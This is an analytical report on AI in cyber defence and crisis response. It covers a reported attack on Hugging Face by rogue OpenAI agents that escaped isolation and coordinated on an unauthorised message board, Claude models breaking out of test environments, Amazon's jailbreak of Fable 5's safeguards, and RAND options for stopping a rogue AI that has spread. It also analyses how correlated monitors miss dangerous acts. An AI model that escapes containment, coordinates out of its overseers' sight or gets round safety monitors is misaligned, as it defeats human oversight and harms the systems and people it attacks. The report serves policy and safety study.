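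Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos to write fixes, but who controls the code seems to matter at least as much as which model writes the fix. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were repairing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

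This supports the weak claim that defenders should use existing AI. It gives less support to the strong claim that they need a more capable model soon, since paying maintainers might fix more flaws than a better way of finding them would. Anthropic's fund for open-source security, announced in August, offers $35 million in credits for using Claude. Volunteers can use the credits to automate some of their work, but not to cover their living expenses. *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026), which announced a further security programme in October, acknowledged that Glasswing had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

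### Whether attackers or defenders have gained more

A long queue of unfixed flaws is dangerous. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Criminals could then use those models to find many of the same flaws while maintainers were still working through the reports. A fix can also help attackers at first, because it shows them where the flaw was and many users take weeks to install it. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to the ratings company Moody's, exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

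Independent tests show that AI has become much better at cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), the policy institute IAPS interprets the independent evaluations as evidence of significant advances in finding flaws, exploiting them and automating attacks. It urges policymakers to treat the trend as a national security risk.

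The evidence from real attacks is less alarming. Garrity found in November that attackers were exploiting almost none of the publicly catalogued flaws from Glasswing. Defenders may have fixed those flaws in time, or attackers may have had easier ways to break in, such as stolen passwords.

None of these results directly measures whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more. A simulated attack shows what a model can do against a test network, and the number of flaws found shows how much defenders have learned. To find out who has gained more, researchers would have to compare losses from cyberattacks with what they would have been without AI. Attackers will most likely gain first, while old software is full of flaws that AI can find quickly, and defenders will gain later if they repair or replace that software. Anthropic expects roughly this and is confident about the later gains, but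 that is a forecast from a company that sells the tools.

### Protection that does not depend on AI

Some defences work without anyone finding flaws one at a time. In older programming languages such as C, a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data. If a form has room for 20 characters and an attacker sends 200, the other 180 may overwrite data that controls what the program does next. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most errors of this kind. Google has reported that memory errors fell from 76% of the vulnerabilities in its Android operating system in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as programmers wrote more of their new code in safer languages.

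AI can speed up rewriting old programs, and Anthropic lists this among the uses of Mythos. But the finished program is safer because of the language it is written in, so its owner does not need an AI as capable as the attacker's to keep it safe. The owner must make sure that the new version still does everything the old one did.

Backups limit the harm when an attack succeeds. If criminals scramble a hospital's records and demand a ransom, the hospital can restore them from copies kept offline, no matter how capable the AI used in the attack. But backups cannot stop the criminals from publishing records they have already stolen.

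A water company could also disconnect its pump controls from the internet. Engineers would then have to visit the pumps to adjust them, and an attacker might still trick someone into plugging in an infected device. For systems that have to stay online, Anthropic recommends long-standing measures such as safer default settings, detailed logs and requiring more than a password to log in. These help even when a fix arrives late.

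In the feedback model, such measures are substitutes that lower k, because a company that buys them after an attack has less reason to buy more AI. They also make each attack less harmful. But many organisations have put them off for years, and a company that would not pay for proper backups before an attack may find an AI product easier to buy afterward.

### Weak encryption and a replacement that was ready

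In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each had discovered, while testing unreleased AI models, that some of the encryption used across the internet was weaker than people had thought. The weakness is in the mathematics itself, so it had been there from the start, and repairing any single program could not remove it. The companies had already told the American government, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

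Officials described the danger inconsistently. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both descriptions could be accurate if the weaknesses take time to exploit.

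The government mainly advised moving faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. NIST, the American standards agency, published the first standards for these methods in 2024. They use different mathematics, and the newly discovered weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

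Nobody needs a frontier model to run the new encryption. A bank can protect itself against this discovery by replacing one mathematical method with another, which makes this a good example of a defence quite different from the attack. But the replacement existed only because cryptographers had spent years preparing for a different threat. Without that work, the bank might have had to choose between weak encryption and taking some services offline. The switch also does not protect messages an attacker has already copied, since the attacker can keep them until they can be read.

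The companies conclude something closer to the strong claim. They say finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The early warning may be extremely valuable if another country's researchers were about to find the same weaknesses, but if nobody else was close, the companies have created dangerous knowledge that someone might steal. Outsiders cannot tell which is true while the methods and dates remain secret.

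Capable AI may also help test the replacement cryptographic method. As Anthropic and OpenAI point out, people come to trust such a method when it withstands repeated attempts to break it. Ordinary users don't need frontier models, but the people who set the standards may want the best model available so that they can find weaknesses before attackers do.

### An attack that led defenders to ask for fewer restrictions

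The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised a different problem, because the models that could have helped already existed. Cody (2026), in *The AI Attack Was American But the Defense Was Chinese*, identifies the attackers as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI system, which took tens of thousands of actions without a person directing them. An independent investigation later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board despite attempts to isolate them. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026).

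Hugging Face's staff used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because of the safety filters on American models. They wanted fewer restrictions on existing AI more than they wanted more capable AI. The best Chinese models were probably some months behind the best American ones, so Hugging Face seems to have studied the attack with a weaker model than those that carried it out. This is some evidence that a defender does not always need AI as capable as its attacker's. But analysing the traces of an attack is easier than stopping one as it happens, and the episode provides little evidence about whether a weaker model could do that.

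Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because criminals could use the same skills. The Defense tier introduced in October covers incident response, so it should help future victims. Those that apply before an attack will benefit most, because they may not have time to wait for approval during one. Looser rules also give criminals more reason to pose as defenders.

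Other people drew different conclusions from the same attack, which could be used to argue for either more AI or less. Cody judged that the American AI industry could neither restrain its own models nor protect its users. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), published by the security company ESET, argued that hacking by autonomous AI makes human oversight more important.

### Stopping a rogue AI that has spread

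The agents in the Hugging Face attack acted outside their makers' control, but a rogue AI that had copied itself around the world would be far more dangerous. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a researcher at the policy institute RAND, examines what the American government could do about such an AI. The paper considers only extreme cases, in which the AI threatens humanity or the survival of the government, and requires options to work worldwide, at short notice and, at least in theory, without help from other countries.

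One option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, which would send an electromagnetic pulse to the ground and might burn out the electronics the AI runs on. Each explosion would produce a near-maximum pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take some 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. The computers might still survive, because a metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and the design of data centres may protect the computers inside well.

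The pulse could also destroy the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success could be met, and prefers cutting the power to particular data centres if people know where the AI is.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies. The most practical method may be to switch off the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most websites would remain reachable for about a day. The AI could also store the addresses and use them directly.

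The government could instead make the largest network companies stop announcing the routes that data should take. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up its own routes. Cutting the physical connections would be harder still, because there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,500 places where networks exchange traffic. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by other routes. Any shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

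The remaining option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. Vermeer considers narrow tools with little or no ability to pursue goals of their own. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find the rogue AI and delete it from infected machines. These tools could be more precise than a nuclear pulse, but they remain speculative. Nobody knows whether they would work against a sophisticated opponent, and people might lose control of them too. To work, they would have to spread across other people's computers, which is part of what makes a rogue AI hard to stop.

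Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that preventing such an AI is far more important. He leaves out local measures, such as separating networks, which could be enough for a smaller incident. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, discusses a more hopeful RAND paper on protecting American infrastructure against a future superintelligence. The post points out that infrastructure that could withstand a superintelligence would also protect people from a company or government that controlled one. People would also not have to trust another AI to stay on their side.

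### When the remedy shares the defect

A company that replaces a rogue AI with a newer model may find that the new model has the same fault. Developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, and some train new models on the output of older ones. A false lesson that one model learned could therefore turn up in another. Models from different companies have already failed in similar ways. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and got into real systems. OpenAI's agents had also broken out of a test before they attacked Hugging Face. The companies' test environments may have been partly to blame, so these incidents do not prove that the models share a fault.

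A formula shows why shared faults matter. Suppose two AI monitors watch a third system, and each misses a fraction p of its dangerous acts. In a share c of cases the two monitors think alike, so they either both notice the danger or both miss it. In the rest, their mistakes are independent. The chance that both miss a dangerous act is then:

Chance both miss = c·p + (1 − c)·p²

If p is 10%, the chance that both monitors make a mistake is 1% when their mistakes are fully independent and 10% when the monitors are identical, so a second identical monitor is useless. The table gives invented numbers for the cases in between.

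| Pair of monitors | p | c | Chance both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| More capable, equally similar | 5% | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| No more capable, but less alike | 10% | 0.1 | 1.9% |

In this example, making the monitors less alike helps more than halving each one's error rate. Adding more monitors of the same kind hardly helps. If a third monitor shared the others' blind spots, the chance that all three missed the danger would still be about 5%, and further copies could not bring it below that.

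Faults might also spread after training, if AI systems influence one another. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on their unauthorised message board before hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. The messages may not have caused the attack, since agents with similar training might have behaved alike anyway.

In the formula, such contact could raise both p and c. Two monitors from different companies might make different mistakes at first, then pick up the same bad habit while working together. This is a reason to keep defensive AIs apart and to test them in groups as well as alone.

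The makers of a replacement would also have to show that it was safe. A more capable model could do more damage if its training had gone wrong, so they would need better evidence that it was aligned than they had for the old one. They would have to produce that evidence quickly, just after an accident had shown that their methods could fail.

### Narrow and differently built systems

Defenders could try to avoid a shared fault by using a different kind of AI, such as the specialised models Nouri proposes. A model trained only on a power grid's readings could not write code or persuade anyone, and if it failed, it would probably fail for different reasons from a chatbot. But a narrow model can watch only for the kinds of trouble its designers anticipated, and a rogue AI might cause a different kind.

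In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a more general alternative, a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world and answer questions about it without having goals of its own. It could act as a guardrail for other systems. For example, an AI agent might ask to switch off part of a hospital's network. If the Scientist AI estimated a 3% chance of serious harm and the hospital had set a limit of 1%, the guardrail would block the request.

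If the design worked, defenders could use a very capable AI without trusting its intentions. The design is therefore a reply to the objection about shared faults, but it doesn't show that a weak AI could guard a strong one. The guardrail would have to understand the agent's plan well enough to estimate the harm, and for a very capable agent this might take a frontier model. The guardrail might also share some errors with other models if its makers trained it on the same data. A strict limit on estimated harm would block many harmless requests, and operators in a hurry might raise it.

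A guardrail also protects only the systems whose owners install it. Vermeer lists Bengio's proposal among the ways to keep an AI from going rogue, separately from tools for fighting one that already has. A rogue AI running on stolen computers would not submit its plans for approval. If governments bought guardrails only after such an AI had escaped, they could protect the agents they still controlled, but they would need something else to stop the escaped one.

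## How governments have responded, in June 2026 and in simulated catastrophes

In an AI catastrophe, officials would have to choose a defence before experts agreed on which worked best. No government has faced this yet, but in June 2026 the American government forced a leading developer to take its most capable models offline. Since 2020, researchers have also run dozens of exercises in which officials and experts act out an AI crisis.

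### Nine hours to withdraw a model

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

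On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. When that failed, the government turned to export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred every foreign national from using either model.

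The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, because the government treats giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the 90-minute demand.

### Why the government acted

The order cited national security without giving details. Officials feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models and use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's method got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Security staff use such code, called a proof of concept, to understand a flaw, but attackers can also build on it.

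Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. So Anthropic was judging the danger by what Amazon's jailbreak had produced, and the official by what the underlying model could do. Both approaches are reasonable, but the official's would justify a ban even if the jailbreak was harmless.

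Distrust also played a part. Before Fable's release, Anthropic had told officials that it was giving Mythos access to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 they had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

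Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had told federal agencies to stop using the models. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complained that the company had dismissed their concerns about Fable. Anthropic denied refusing to fix the problem.

### Defenders ask for the models back

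Over the following weekend Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The letter said the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders" while Chinese models were only months behind.

News reports gave different numbers of signers, mainly because the letter stayed open for signatures. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 on Sunday evening, 14 June. *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (Nusca, 2026) reported more than 125 by Tuesday morning, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 the same day. Defense One (2026) gave the lowest figure, "30-plus", probably from an early version of the list.

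The letter also argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and a Chinese model could all do what had alarmed the government. That weakens the case for the ban, but it also suggests that defenders had lost less than the letter implied, since they could still use those models. Fable was of limited use for security work anyway, because Fable's safeguards, according to the letter itself, were so strict that security experts joked about them on launch day.

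The loss of Mythos 5 probably mattered more, though to far fewer people. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that many companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test defences. She thought the ban would shorten the time they had to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI.

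Some critics of the ban thought defenders had greater needs than a better model. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. He concluded that the government should focus on making computer systems harder to attack instead of policing which models exist.

The order's export controls also cut off parts of the NSA, which had lobbied for such controls. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some of the agency's analysts could no longer use the model, although the NSA may have kept earlier versions. An American official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams, which attack its networks to find weaknesses, had lost access because they had been using Mythos through Glasswing.

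### How access returned

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July.

In return, Anthropic "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

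Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before release. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic also began drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, a common way to score jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use or was easy to find.

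This outcome resembles repair demand, because the government agreed to let people use the same model once its maker had added a better safeguard, which was itself an AI system. But the government also gained more influence over future releases. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that it had created "a de-facto licensing regime".

It is unclear how much the security experts' letter contributed to the reversal. The controls stayed in place for 16 days after the letter came out, and talks had reached an impasse in the first week. The new classifier gave officials a technical reason to relent. They may also have worried about a lawsuit; Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought the order was "on very shaky legal ground". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an open fight with the government could have deterred investors.

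The order in which the models returned is better evidence that officials valued AI as protection. Organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back five days before the public got Fable back, although Mythos had fewer safeguards. A government could favour defenders in the same way after a disaster.

However, nobody had died or lost electricity in June. Fable had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. After a real catastrophe, officials would have a much stronger reason to keep a model offline, but hospitals and banks would also find it much harder to do without the model if they had been using it for years.

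### An attack by rogue AI agents

RAND has used tabletop exercises, in which people talk through their response to an invented crisis, to study AI disasters on a larger scale. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise set 12 to 18 months in the future. Participants play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

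In the first turn, an unknown attacker has taken control of self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

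RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

| Group | Current or former officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The players first wanted to know who had attacked. If it was China, they would regard the attack as an act of war and want to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would want China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. They thought doing both would be very difficult, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the response.

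Every group tried to shut down machines that the AI might have infected and to disconnect critical infrastructure. But the players doubted that the government could do this. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and would have needed help from the many companies, some of them abroad, that build and run those systems. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to cooperate with China. They also looked for ways to attack the agents, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

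In every group, at least some players also argued that defending against future AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI. They wanted plans that would let the government develop and deploy AI for cyberdefence quickly. The same groups that tried to shut down infected systems also asked for new AI.

The idea could have come up in all four groups even if four-fifths of the players never mentioned it. If each player independently had a one-in-five chance of raising it, the chance that at least one player in every group would do so is about 77%, given the groups' sizes.

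Smith and colleagues list three capabilities as the players' priorities: faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. AI for cyberdefence was also not among them. The players thought that faster analysis might require a partnership with AI companies, because most of the experts work there.

### A pandemic and an offending national champion

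Participants in a simulated pandemic asked for something different. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several countries and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance, or monitoring for new diseases so that officials can respond early. Like Buterin's air filters, this monitoring does not have to be as capable as the AI that designed the virus. As in the historical cases, people asked for a substitute when they saw one that would protect them.

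Restricting AI was not the obvious response, even though the simulated pandemic began with AI. The participants had to judge whether restricting AI models would be more useful than concentrating on the people who might misuse them, and to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress.

Governments may find it harder to restrict a company they have supported. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members, with 15 to 20 officials in each. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the state had funded and publicly backed its developer.

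Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a company that the country regarded as a strategic asset. The officials also could not reliably assess the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of the risks. The American government did not have to admit a failure or damage a strategic asset in June, when it acted against a private company that many officials already distrusted.

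In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download, so restricting FlowGPT offered little protection. The officials considered limiting access to the AI but also discussed simulating attacks on critical systems to find weaknesses.

The officials' priorities for the future included agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, reviews of how exposed important systems were, and experts who could evaluate AI independently. They also saw the crisis as a chance to get money and political support for lasting improvements. Much of this spending would go to people and institutions and would not require a new frontier model.

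### When the emergency is a rival

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, tested the fear of falling behind in a scenario with no disaster. In six runs, players learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had reached AGI and asked for government support.

Players often proposed more investment and looser energy rules, and they saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who worried most about China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Unlike the players in Tan's race model, this second group did not assume that the rival would go ahead.

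In Intelligence Rising, an earlier game that simulates such a race, teams play governments and technology companies trying to build extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

Companies generally raced one another. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in private. Governments were slow to make policy and usually reacted to events. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and even when the teams had one, deception was common. Disruptions to the supply of computer chips slowed AI development but did not stop it. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so the first to build it did not necessarily get all the benefits.

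These findings support the prediction that a crisis would not easily stop a race, but they come from the recollections of the game's three lead facilitators. The game also assumes a race from the start, and it is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. It is better evidence of how people behave once they are racing than of whether a disaster would start or stop a race.

A military emergency could also change how much freedom officials allow AI, even if they buy no more of it. Breaking Defense, a military news site, describes a US Army exercise with Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies. In its 2027 scenario, an enemy uses AI to launch repeated cyberattacks that adapt to the army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders can respond. Brandon Pugh, the Army Secretary's principal cyber adviser, told reporters that during such attacks there might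 be "a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime" about how closely people supervise the defence. Officials might then decide that human supervision makes a system too slow, even if they had considered it too risky to run unsupervised before the war.

### What role-play can tell

RAND runs its exercises to discover what officials would need to know and be able to do, and does not present them as forecasts. Rich Girven, who worked on the pandemic exercise, calls AI crisis planning "still largely speculative".

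The organisers also influence what players discuss. In Robot Insurgency, players considered options that their fictional staffs had prepared, and RAND slightly revised the scenario and the options between runs. RAND also invited many of the players because they worked on AI or had shown an interest in it. A more typical group of officials might have thought less about AI and more about familiar measures such as emergency powers.

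Players also face no real consequences for their decisions. Someone who recommends shutting down the water system for a week does not have to explain it to the people left without water. In June, officials heard from at least six companies before issuing the order, and from angry customers and security experts afterwards. Players can discuss such pressure in a two-hour exercise, but they don't experience it or face the threat of a lawsuit.

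The exercises and the June order differ most in how carefully people examined the evidence. Players in Robot Insurgency spent much of their time trying to work out who was to blame, and they wanted better analysis before committing to a response. Real officials shut down two models about a day after Jassy's call, over a jailbreak whose results weaker models could reproduce. This suggests that governments may act faster and on less evidence than players do in exercises, although a mistaken withdrawal is much easier to reverse than a mistaken military response.

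The exercises are more informative about what governments lack. If no one in a room of experienced officials knows which systems to disconnect or whom to call in Beijing, officials will not know in a real crisis either. These gaps affect demand for AI because an official who cannot shut down infected machines has fewer alternatives to an AI defence that a company says is ready.

### What governments have prepared

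Ten days before the June order, President Trump signed an executive order providing for a clearinghouse where federal agencies would share information about vulnerabilities. Axios expected the clearinghouse to handle reports of jailbreaks as well, but questioned whether the administration still had enough cybersecurity experts after several departures. If it works, a company like Amazon will not need a chance conversation at the White House to get a dangerous flaw examined.

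RAND has also studied how the American government should respond to AI-enabled cyberattacks. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends more exercises, more AI experts in government and more resilient infrastructure. It also recommends using AI responsibly in cyberdefence, which supports the weak claim that defenders should use existing AI.

Britain has gone further in checking what its government could do in an emergency. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team tried to find fault with the results. But Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged extremely unlikely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that these limits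 exclude the kind of unfamiliar disaster that AI could cause.

They cite Britain's pandemic planning as a warning. Pandemic flu was at the top of the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. A government that prepared only for AI-assisted hacking could be equally unready for a rogue AI.

Mengesha and colleagues propose listing many different AI disasters and asking which government powers would help in each. For example, planners might consider an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers, and ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order the computers' owner to switch them off. A power that helped in many scenarios would be worth having even if nobody knew which disaster was most likely.

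In a small trial, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 powers on their list. Bringing government bodies together and acting jointly with other countries were useful in the most scenarios. Containing AI systems already in use was needed less often but was the power most likely to decide the outcome. The researchers did the rating themselves and put little weight on the exact order.

Their trial found that existing institutions could handle part of a biological or cyber emergency caused by AI, but were much less ready for a loss of control over AI. In some rogue-AI scenarios, the whole response could fail if any one of 12 of the 13 powers was missing. Governments therefore seem least prepared for the kind of catastrophe in which buying another AI would be riskiest.
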